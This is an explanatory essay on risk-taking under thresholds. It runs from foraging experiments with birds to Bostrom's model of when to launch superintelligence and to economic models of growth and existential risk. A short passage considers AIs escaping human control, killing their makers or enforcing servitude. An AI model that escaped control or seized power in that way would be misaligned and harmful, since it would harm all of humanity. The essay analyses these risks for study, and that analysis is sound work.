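More spread in the possible results helps those who expect to miss a threshold and hurts those who expect to clear it. The help can be worth a lower average. A bird that expects 560 seeds at the steady patch should still prefer the variable patch if it yielded only 540 on average, because the bird would then have a 15% chance of surviving. The roulette player also accepts a lower average in return for more spread, and a later section considers long-shot plans for AI that rest on similar reasoning.

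The rule can fail when rewards are skewed. A patch that yields 3,000 seeds one day in five and 200 on the other days averages 760, well above 602, but a bird that relies on it has a four in five chance of starving on any given day. A second threshold can also change the answer. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) considers an animal that needs a certain amount of food to survive and a larger amount to breed. If survival is worth 5 and survival with breeding is worth 7, a steady patch is worth 5 to an animal that expects to land halfway between the two thresholds. A patch that brings it exactly to one threshold or the other, with equal chances, is worth 6. A patch with twice that spread either kills it or lets it breed, and is worth 3.5. In one experiment, rufous hummingbirds did prefer an intermediate amount of variation.

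### Juncos and millet seeds

Thomas Caraco, Steven Martindale and Thomas Whittam published the first direct test in 1980, using seven yellow-eyed juncos, which are small North American songbirds. All five birds that could expect enough food preferred a perch with a constant number of seeds. The four that could not expect enough preferred a perch where the number varied around the same average. Two birds took part in both halves, and both switched their preference.

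Caraco (1981) followed this up in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* with 84 tests on four birds of a related species. A junco in his aviary ate about 765 millet seeds a day to keep its weight steady, and still needed 602 after its first 90 minutes of feeding. Caraco then took the food away for one to four hours before feeding the bird at a controlled rate. In each test the bird made 24 forced visits to learn what two feeding stations offered, then chose between them 25 times. For instance, one station might always give three seeds, and the other none or six with equal chances. Caraco counted a preference when the bird picked one station at least 18 times.

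| Seeds the bird could expect by lights-out | Preferred the constant station | No clear preference | Preferred the variable station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 (well above 602) | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| 585 (roughly balanced) | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| 270 (far below 602) | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The hungry birds' switch fits the theory less well than the totals suggest. Even a junco that won every gamble for the rest of the day would have collected at most twice 270 seeds, or 540, which is less than the 602 it needed to keep its weight constant. The birds may have been able to survive the night on less than 602, but the variable station could hardly have improved their chances unless the true threshold was far lower. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes a revision of the rule by Lim and colleagues that makes the same point. An animal with a very low or very high energy budget should be indifferent again, because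 neither option is likely to change whether it survives.

Later experiments gave weaker support. In 2013 Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed the field and found that only 10 of 35 studies showed the predicted switch when researchers changed the animals' energy budget and varied the amount of food. The share of failures had grown over time, even though journals probably favoured positive results. Kacelnik and El Mouden also argued that researchers should not have expected the early experiments to succeed, mainly because the theory assumed that the animals knew all the probabilities. They recommended models based on how animals learn and perceive quantities. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* reports a typical partial result. Rats spent less time in variable patches when patches were close together, and were indifferent when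 patches were far apart. This change is in the direction the rule predicts, but the rats never preferred variation.

Houston and Rosenström add a test based on the order of choices. An animal that follows the energy budget rule should never leave the variable option because of a loss, since the loss puts it further below the threshold. Rats, monkeys and people often stay after a win and switch after a loss. Houston and Rosenström defend the logic of the rule but conclude that the field lacks a simple, well-supported general account of how animals respond to variable food. The rule's mathematics is therefore better supported than its predictions about animals.

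### More than one night

Winter lasts many nights, and a bird with a 24% chance of surviving each one has less than one chance in a million of surviving ten. Gambling makes sense on the first night if the alternative is almost certain death, but it saves the bird only if conditions soon improve. Houston and Rosenström explain that when a bird must avoid starvation over a series of days, reserves above the threshold are still valuable because they keep it from starting the next day nearly empty. Each additional unit of reserves is worth less than the last, which favours a steady food supply.

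A bird can also avoid reaching the point where it has to gamble. In *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*, Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018) describe how small birds store more fat when temperatures or food supplies vary more, although the extra weight makes it harder to escape predators. Caraco noted that a bird in a poor environment might do better to cut its energy needs, if it can, and keep avoiding variation.

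Dangers other than starvation can make the variable option the better choice. If an animal can breed once it has enough energy, and a predator might kill it tomorrow whatever it does, then the longer it takes to gain that energy, the more likely it is to die before breeding. Houston and Rosenström report that the animal may then do best to choose the variable option even when it expects to gain food on average.

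### The bird's lineage

A choice that is best for one bird can be bad for its lineage if all its relatives make the same choice and fail together. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, simulated 5,000 individuals over 2,000 seasons to find out when this matters. A safe option always pays 1.8. A variable option pays 0.2 or 3.8 with equal probability, so it averages 2. Each individual adds up its payoffs over one or more choices before it reproduces.

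The variable option does better when individuals have independent luck. When they all have the same luck, the lineage's success depends on its geometric mean payoff, which for the variable option rises with the number of choices in a lifetime. The table gives the geometric mean per choice.

| Choices before reproducing | Variable option, shared luck | Safe option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.80 |
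| 2 | 1.32 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 1.80 |

When individuals make only one choice in a lifetime, a bad season cuts the whole lineage's payoff to a tenth of its average. When they make ten, good and bad luck mostly cancel out within each lifetime, before reproduction multiplies the result. In the simulations, populations whose members made ten choices evolved to take the variable option almost every time, however closely the members' luck was linked.

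Haaland and colleagues then added an S-shaped relation between energy and reproductive success, so that individuals in poor condition can do better by gambling, as in the energy budget rule. Selection favoured caution only when individuals made one or two choices in a lifetime and both condition and luck were similar across individuals. A bird makes thousands of feeding choices, so its lineage gains little if it departs from what is best for the individual. Haaland and colleagues expect the conflict between individual and lineage to matter more for decisions that animals make only a few times, such as where to migrate or how many eggs to lay, when a single bad season can hit the whole population.

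## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

A bird that expects to starve before morning is better off gambling. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a similar case for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, even if it might kill everyone. He compares the project to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers had. The patient may die during surgery but will die fairly soon without it, and a successful operation would add many years of life. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

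Nobody can stake only a tenth of humanity on a superintelligence launch, so the launch is an indivisible bet, like the one in which staking a single cent put the player's whole fortune at risk. The only choices are whether to launch and when.

Bostrom starts with whether. He takes the average living person to have 40 years left. After a successful launch, he assumes, everyone would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone at once, launching now raises life expectancy compared with never launching when

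(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. At a risk of exactly 97%, a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average.

The highest acceptable risk would drop to 33% if success brought 60 years of life instead of 1,400. The calculation assumes that a person's tenth century is worth as much to them as the first. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. With Cramer's square-root utility, described in the section on repeated bets, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 83%. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be misleading, because the calculation shows only the risk levels at which launching raises life expectancy and leaves out much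 else that matters.

### Waiting for a better surgeon

A patient can also put off the operation until it becomes safer. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research cuts the launch risk by a fixed proportion each year, while everyone alive faces a constant yearly chance of dying of 1/40, or 2.5%. Let m₀ stand for that mortality, m₁ for the much lower mortality after a successful launch, and k for the rate at which launch risk falls. The life expectancy of people alive today is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

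(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year (k = 0.105), the threshold is about 19%. In the model, it is best to wait if the starting risk is higher than this and to launch immediately if it is lower. The table gives the best delays Bostrom found for a range of starting risks.

| Yearly cut in risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
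| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31. A reader who rebuilt the model found the slip, and the formula confirms the correction.)

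The longest delays come from a high starting risk combined with slow but real progress in reducing it. Fast progress soon makes the risk low enough to launch, while waiting isn't worthwhile if progress is very slow. If launching has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that risk shrinks by 1% a year, the best policy for people alive now is to launch immediately.

The constant 2.5% mortality makes short delays look more harmful than they are. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of 8 billion people. The rate for people now alive will rise as they age, but only over decades. With mortality at 1% a year, the formula's best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is 8.6 years instead of eight months.

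### Distant years and better years

Many people care less about distant years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an endless life is worth about 33 years lived now. By this measure, the 40 years of expected life without superintelligence count as about 18, and the 1,400 with it count as about 33. The highest risk worth taking in an immediate, one-time choice drops from 97% to 44%.

The best delay also gets longer. It rises from eight months to 2.6 years for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, and from zero to 29 years for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year.

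Bostrom then supposes that life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, and the 29-year wait falls back to zero. If the improvement is large enough, discounting gives people a reason to hurry, since delay postpones the better life. Adding diminishing returns to length of life, which builds in some aversion to risk, lengthens the wait again. Even then, people facing a 50% risk of universal death that falls by 10% a year should wait 8.4 years and launch when the risk is about 21%.

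### Fast to capability, then a pause

These calculations assume that a system is ready to launch today and that safety improves steadily. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a later version, which splits the wait before launch into the periods before and after artificial general intelligence, or AGI, becomes possible. (AGI usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, and Bostrom does not separate it sharply from superintelligence.) In the first period, safety researchers can study only weaker systems. In the second, they can test the real system and use its help, so he expects safety to improve quickly at first and then more slowly.

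In one scenario the system already exists. Its risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. The risk falls by nearly half in the first 1.3 years, then by less than a quarter of what is left over the following five. If the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is when the rapid progress ends. If it starts at 5%, the best pause is under four months, and if it starts at 80%, 6.3 years.

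This pattern also gives people a reason to reach AGI sooner. Bostrom's motto for moving quickly to AGI and then pausing is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose reaching AGI would normally take five years, during which the risk would start at 20% and fall by 5% a year. If developers took the five years and then paused for nine months, they would launch after 5.8 years with a risk of 9.4%. If they could skip the five years and pause for 1.3 years, they would launch four and a half years earlier with a risk of 10.5%.

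The case for hurrying depends on the assumed burst of safety progress once the system is finished. Expressed as continuous rates, the risk in this scenario falls about 23 times faster in the first months with the finished system than in the years before it. Bostrom presents these rates as illustrations, without measurements to support them. The burst would also have to be just as large if researchers rushed and spent less time on the weaker systems.

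*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies the timing of a pause more directly by comparing the same pause at two dates on one development path. Knowledge from an early pause protects more of the path, but it loses value as models change. A late pause can use stronger models, which may make safety research more productive. Either date can be better, depending on how quickly knowledge loses value and how much more productive research becomes. In the paper's example, a 12-month pause that moves research computing to safety makes safety knowledge grow 2.16 times as fast as usual. Growth in knowledge is not the same as a fall in risk, but a factor of about two is far below a factor of 23.

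Bostrom's last model adds tests. Decision-makers start by treating seven risk levels from 1% to 99% as equally likely, and they revise that estimate after a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years, at a slightly higher risk. Testing improves the plan in both scenarios because decision-makers launch early if the system passes and hold back if it fails, so there is no gain if they would launch regardless of the results.

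### How a pause can go wrong

Nobody can simply set the launch date, and Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could be worse than none. If it came too early, people might conclude that it had been pointless and refuse a useful one later. Rules might add paperwork without reducing the danger. Work might move underground, to less careful countries, or into military programmes if governments exempted national security. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making progress afterwards faster and more dangerous. Enforcement might require a control apparatus that pushed politics towards totalitarianism, and a temporary pause might become a permanent ban.

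The danger of a pause depends on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to spend its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear who leads and that any lead is a few months, whereas the best pause in the scenario above lasts 1.3 years. A government moratorium could last longer, with more risk of bureaucracy and militarisation. An international ban with real verification would prevent some of the evasion but would be the hardest to lift, since no country outside it could carry on.

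*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues mainly from the fear that a pause in AI development could become permanent. It attributes AI progress to steadily improving computer chips and a surge of investment that depends on momentum and market mood. On this view, a pause would break the momentum and probably bring on an "AI winter", leaving only better chips to drive progress. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

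An AI winter would eventually end, though, because better chips would make the project cheap enough to restart. Whether a delay of decades would be a disaster depends on whose losses one counts.

### One person's hazard and the species's

Bostrom cites a simpler model that Binder published in 2021. It weighs state risk, which builds up the longer a condition lasts, against transition risk, which comes once, with a change from one condition to another. Here the state risk is the yearly chance that a war, an engineered plague or something else ends humanity before it has a superintelligence to protect it, and the transition risk is the risk of launching one.

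Let h be the yearly hazard and P the launch risk, which falls at rate k. The chance of surviving t years and then launching successfully is

exp(−ht) × (1 − P).

Waiting a little longer lowers the first factor at the proportional rate h. It raises the second at the proportional rate kP/(1 − P), because P shrinks by kP a year. The product is highest when the two rates are equal, so people should wait until the proportional gain in safety has fallen to the level of the background hazard. Solving for P gives

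P = h / (k + h).

This is almost Bostrom's rule if h is one person's mortality, because the two formulas then differ only by the tiny mortality that remains after a successful launch. They give different answers when h is the hazard of the whole species.

Suppose the launch risk is 20% now and falls at a rate k of 5% a year. If the yearly extinction hazard h is 0.1%, which is a guess, the threshold is 0.001/0.051, or about 2%, and the risk takes about 46 years to fall that far. If h is 2.5%, the mortality in Bostrom's model, the threshold is 33%. The risk is already below that, so the best time to launch is now.

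| Delay | Risk at launch | Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch | Chance that a given person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 years | 12% | 87% | 68% |
| 20 years | 7% | 91% | 56% |
| 46 years | 2% | 94% | 31% |
| 100 years | 0.1% | 90% | 8% |

Each person's chance of survival falls with every year of delay, while humanity's rises for nearly half a century. Ordinary deaths are spread out and births replace them, so 62 million deaths a year don't bring the species closer to extinction. A failed launch would kill everyone at once, and extinction is permanent. In population ecology terms, the column for humanity shows the survival of a lineage, and the column for a given person shows the survival of one of its members.

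Bostrom's scenario with the burst of safety progress shows the same divergence. With a starting risk of 20%, his best pause for living people is 1.3 years. To maximise humanity's chance of survival, with the same guess of 0.1% a year, the best pause would be about 33 years.

The guess matters a good deal, because at 1% a year the 46-year wait in the worked example shrinks to less than four years. But the species's hazard includes only disasters from which humanity could never recover, and a nuclear war that set civilisation back by centuries might not be one of them. Bostrom replied to a commenter that such a collapse would still be devastating for the people living through it, which is a reason to include it in the individual's hazard.

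By the same figures, a winter like wolajacy's would have to delay launch by more than 220 years before an immediate launch at a 20% risk became the better choice for humanity, provided that safety work continued in the meantime. If the winter also stopped safety research, humanity would gain nothing from it.

The gap between the two thresholds also creates a problem for safety research. A ruler who cares only about personal survival might launch at any risk below 33%. A published technique that cut the risk from 40% to 30% could therefore tempt that ruler to launch at fifteen times the best level of risk for humanity.

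### Future people, shared deaths and consent

Bostrom's paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. His earlier work on extinction mostly took an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live later. In 2003 he argued from that view that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He says he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may belong in a more plausible mixture of views.

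The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, regards the stated limits as a kind of deniability clause and thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis and postpone the other. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a user called habryka objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality. Another commenter doubted that most people care much about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. But this evidence counts against a stronger claim than habryka's, since a person can care far less about future people than about living ones and still object to there being none.

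Even a modest concern for later generations delays the launch by years. The reader who corrected Bostrom's table also calculated what would happen if living people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait before launch grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction falls from 19% to 6%. The microbes that grew slightly slower than the fastest rate made a similar trade.

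The reader also attacked the surgery comparison. In a footnote, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* allows the launch risk to mean the expected fraction of people who die. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the others. Almost everyone would call the second deal monstrous. Yet it would leave about 240 million people, who could have children, so anyone who cares at all about the future should think the first deal worse. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not. He added that some people also care about unequal outcomes even when everyone's chances are equal. His answer gives reasons to reject the lottery, but it doesn't show that a shared risk is as good as a divided one, which is the choice the mother with two eggs faced between one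 nest and two.

A simpler count of deaths also leaves out this distinction. *Guys I might be an e/acc* (short for "effective accelerationism", a movement for faster technological progress) supposes that AGI is 40 years away and would end death if it went well, and that a ten-year pause would cut the risk of universal death from 10% to 5%. The pause adds 600 million ordinary deaths and removes 400 million expected deaths from catastrophe, for a net loss of 200 million. It would reduce expected deaths overall if it cut the risk by more than 7.5 percentage points. A reader asked whether this method would make it better for everyone to die now than in a hundred years, and the author agreed that it would. Few other people would accept that conclusion, which suggests that counting deaths leaves out most of what people want from survival.

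Consent is a separate difficulty, because a heart patient decides for herself and bears the risk alone, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk. Haggstrom thinks that nobody should launch without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. He expects that most people would think it absurd to be asked whether they'd accept a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life. Jan Kulveit made the related point on LessWrong that, in Bostrom's analysis, a planner sets the date of the operation regardless of what the patient wants. Bostrom replied that a patient can use such an analysis to make up her own mind. He also thinks that illegitimate processes will probably decide the matter anyway, so people need to know what to push for.

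In Bostrom's model, people with less time left to live should accept a riskier launch. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, his formula implies that someone with eight years left should accept any risk below 54%, while someone with 60 years left should accept only a risk below 13%. He acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, and thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would lead to an earlier launch. The young would then bear a risk that was too high for them.

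### Disputed odds

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) reports its research scientists' view that smarter-than-human AI would bring an unprecedented catastrophe if developed this decade. Bostrom contrasts his paper with the book, writing that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

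His model nonetheless supports a long pause if the risk is as high as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. At a starting risk of 99%, the best delay for people alive today is 16 years if the risk falls by 10% a year and 35 years if it falls by 1%. A 3% discount rate lengthens the 35-year delay to 97 years. With no safety progress, the best policy is never to launch. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a team of genetically enhanced researchers has made it safe. Someone who accepted their odds and cared only about people alive today could support the treaty.

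Less extreme risk estimates still don't settle when to launch. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. At that level of risk, the best choice in Bostrom's basic table could be to launch now, wait four years, or wait nine, depending on how fast safety work reduces the risk.

Nobody has measured that speed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) relies on a judgement that a 12-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, a proportional fall of 47% in a year. If safety work could keep up that pace, Bostrom's formula would give a delay of about 4.8 years for a starting probability of 75%, and less than six months for one of 5%, which is at the low end of the survey medians the paper cites. Varying the judgement about the pause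 changes the paper's estimate of safety research productivity by a factor of two.

Uncertainty about how fast the risk is falling is a reason to wait at first. People can learn something about the rate during a year's delay and still launch the year after, whereas a launch that kills everyone leaves nobody to use the information. The advantage of waiting is smaller if a pause tends to become permanent, as Bostrom and wolajacy fear.

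Progress in medicine is another uncertain input. Several commenters complained that Bostrom estimates safety progress in detail but never estimates the chance that medicine will extend life without superintelligence. He does model the effect of such an advance, and writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they might do best to wait 50 years, because they would face less mortality over that time than in ten years at present rates. He told one commenter that better longevity medicine or cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would be good ways to lengthen the best delay for living people.

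### What counts as an end

The table's species column treats any catastrophe at launch as the end of everything of value. *The standard case for delaying AI* disputes this. It says the argument for caution based on the vast number of possible future lives applies most clearly to something like an asteroid that destroys all complex life. AIs that took over from humans might build an advanced civilisation, and the universe would still be full of intelligent beings capable of creating moral value. On that view, human extinction would not be an absorbing state for civilisation.

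How much this matters depends on the value one places on such successors. If a civilisation of AIs that had killed its makers were worth half as much as a human future, a 20% risk would do as much damage as a 10% risk, and the best delay in the worked example would fall from 46 years to about 33. If the successors were worth 90% as much, the delay would fall to less than five months.

The high figure is hard to defend. These AIs would have escaped human control, so there is little reason to expect them to want what people value, and nobody knows whether they would have experiences at all. The 8 billion people alive now would also be dead whether or not the figure is right. The argument therefore weakens the impersonal case for delay without strengthening Bostrom's case for speed, which rests on saving those people.

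Extinction may also not be the worst result. The LessWrong user cousin_it argued that superintelligence could put most people into inescapable servitude, particularly if a few powerful people succeeded in making it obey only them. Bostrom's first calculation leaves this out, because its worst outcome is an early death. If every failed launch led to 1,400 years of life as bad as a successful one would be good, the highest risk at which launching still raised the average would fall from 97% to 49%. Such servitude would also be an absorbing state, even though people would survive.

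## Faster growth through a dangerous period

The previous section compared the transition risk of launching a superintelligence with the state risk of waiting, using a guess of 0.1% a year for the chance that something else ends humanity first. Slow progress adds to state risk because it keeps humanity in danger for longer.

If advanced technology eventually ends the danger, developing it faster might be safer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and may well be high. They criticize earlier studies for treating a world without growth as perfectly safe.

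### Exposure and speed

A calculation with invented figures shows when speed helps. Suppose humanity faces a hazard of 1% a year until technology makes it safe, which takes 100 years at the present pace. The chance of survival is exp(−hT), where h is the yearly hazard and T is the number of years, as with the islands that a storm could empty. The exposure hT is 1, so the total risk is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. If technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the risk is 39%.

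Hurrying may also make each year more dangerous. If speeding up by a factor a multiplies the hazard by a to the power b, the passage takes T/a years and the exposure becomes

hT × a^(b − 1).

Speeding up lowers the total risk when b is below 1 and raises it when b is above 1. The table shows the effect of doubling the speed.

| b | Yearly hazard at double speed | Total risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
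| 0 | 1% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 51% |
| 1 | 2% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 2.8% | 76% |
| 2 | 4% | 86% |

For pure state risk, b = 0. It is 1 if each dangerous invention carries the same risk however quickly the next one follows. It is higher if inventions that arrive together make each other more dangerous, or if people need time to learn from one before the next arrives.

Real danger is probably a mix of state risk and transition risk. Suppose state risk contributes 0.8% a year and transition risk contributes 0.2% a year, with b = 2. Doubling the speed lowers the total risk from 63% to 55%, and quadrupling it brings the risk back to 63%. If the two rates are swapped, halving the speed is safest. In both cases, stopping makes catastrophe certain because the state risk never ends.

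2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes the general result from the new version of the paper. The safest growth rate may be finite, but it stays positive as long as any state risk exists. This doesn't support 2PM's conclusion that slowing down usually makes collapse more likely, because the safest rate could be positive and still lower than the present one.

### When only the level of technology matters

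In the December 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner develop the argument in three models. The first assumes that the hazard depends only on the level of technology. One level might include the ability both to engineer pathogens and to detect them, and its hazard reflects the balance between the two. Growth takes humanity through every level once, so total exposure is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. Faster growth shortens the time spent at each level and so reduces total exposure.

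An acceleration that lowers humanity's total risk might still raise the risk within the lifetimes of the people living through it. If the hazard is 0.5% a year for the next 50 years, 2% for the 50 years after that, and then zero, the total risk is 71%. Skipping the first stage would cut the total to 63%, but it would raise the risk over the next 50 years from 22% to 63%. Skipping is safer only over horizons longer than about 87 years. In slides for a 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow down.

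The result holds only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, fast enough to keep total exposure finite. Otherwise catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration can't change that, although a permanent one sometimes can. Growth can also make catastrophe come sooner. A world stuck at an annual hazard of 0.1% lasts 1,000 years on average, while one that grows quickly to a permanent annual hazard of 1% lasts about 100.

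The argument also requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard rises in proportion to technology, while safety measures improve only with time and divide the hazard by (1 + t)² after t years. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the hazard adds up to 2 over all time and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving. If technology grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the total is infinite and the chance is zero.

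### Wealth that pays for safety

In the second model the hazard falls because richer people buy more safety. Technology sets the most that people could consume, A. A planner chooses the share x that they do consume, and gives up the rest by banning risky processes, for instance, or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard is a constant times

A^α × x^β,

so it rises with technology and falls as the planner gives up more. The planner maximises people's discounted welfare and needn't care much about the distant future.

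The results depend on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. At γ = 1, or log utility, every 1% rise in consumption is worth the same. Above 1, each further 1% is worth less, and there is a ceiling on how good a year of life can be. A poor society gives up no consumption for safety, and its hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so the planner starts giving up some consumption for safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar path for inequality.

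In their example, technology grows by 2% a year, γ is 1.5 and today's hazard is 0.1% a year. The hazard rises for about another 25 years, to just under 0.2%, before the planner gives up any consumption. Humanity has a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever. A ten-year leap in technology adds 0.7 percentage points to that chance, because humanity skips ten years at a hazard of slightly more than 0.1%. A one-off risk of 1.1% from the leap itself would cancel the gain.

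The dangerous period in this example is also very long, because in the long run the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year and so takes more than 170 years to halve. The share of potential consumption that goes to safety approaches 100%, though consumption still grows by 0.8% a year.

Survival is possible in the model only if γ is above 1. The planner balances the value of 1% more consumption against the damage from a 1% higher hazard. When γ is above 1, the value of 1% more consumption shrinks towards zero while the value of the future levels off, so the hazard has to shrink too. At γ = 1, the hazard falls too slowly to keep total exposure finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic estimates of γ above 1. They also assume that β is greater than α, so society could lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all the proceeds of growth on safety.

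The larger assumption is that policy is as good as the planner's. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that governments do far too little about such risks even by conventional cost-benefit standards. They reply that slowing growth lowers total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of getting richer sooner. They leave the question of how severe it has to be to further research.

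### When invention itself is the danger

In the third model, the hazard depends on both the level of technology and how fast it advances. Without a planner, faster advances lower the total risk only if b is below 1, as in the exposure calculation.

If the planner is already paying for safety, the threshold for b rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the figures in the example. Faster invention raises the hazard, which makes safety spending more worthwhile, so the planner spends more on it. With b = 2, briefly doubling the speed would quadruple the hazard and double total exposure over that stretch of technology if policy stayed the same. With the planner's response, the hazard rises by only about a third and total exposure falls by about a third.

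This response relies on safety measures that cover many dangers at once, such as monitoring sewage for new pathogens, which protects a city however many experiments its laboratories run. Other measures, such as protective equipment, are needed in every laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the model exaggerates the advantage of shared measures, and that in other plausible models policy probably wouldn't make acceleration safer. The threshold stays at 1 until the planner starts spending on safety, which in their example is about 25 years away.

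### A planner who can stop

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, reaches more cautious conclusions in some cases because the planner in his model can stop using AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), he supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction while in use. The model has no state risk, so switching AI off ends the danger as well as the growth, and people keep the consumption they have reached.

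If another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and has a 1% chance of killing everyone, a planner should stop when people value a year of life at 10 times their yearly consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. By Jones's figures, Americans value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption, and the ratio rises as they get richer.

| γ | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
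|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

At γ = 1 the ratio is 6 plus the logarithm of consumption, with today's consumption set to 1, so it reaches 10 only when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At γ = 2 the ratio is seven times consumption minus 1, so it reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. If the hazard is 2% a year, the planner should stop at a ratio of 5. Americans are already above that ratio, so the planner never switches AI on for any value of γ in the table.

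If AI doubled both the growth rate and the hazard, the planner would stop at the same level of consumption after taking the same total risk, because b is 1 in this model. Jones's planner chooses how far to take AI-driven growth, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat the path of development as given and ask how fast to follow it.

Jones's second model has a one-time extinction risk when AI is adopted. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk the planner should accept for different benefits, including a "singularity" that immediately brings infinite consumption.

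| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, there is an upper limit on how good a year of life can be, and people are already fairly close to it, so even infinite consumption would add fairly little. The gains from living longer have no such limit. Halving mortality raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and the acceptable risk to more than a quarter.

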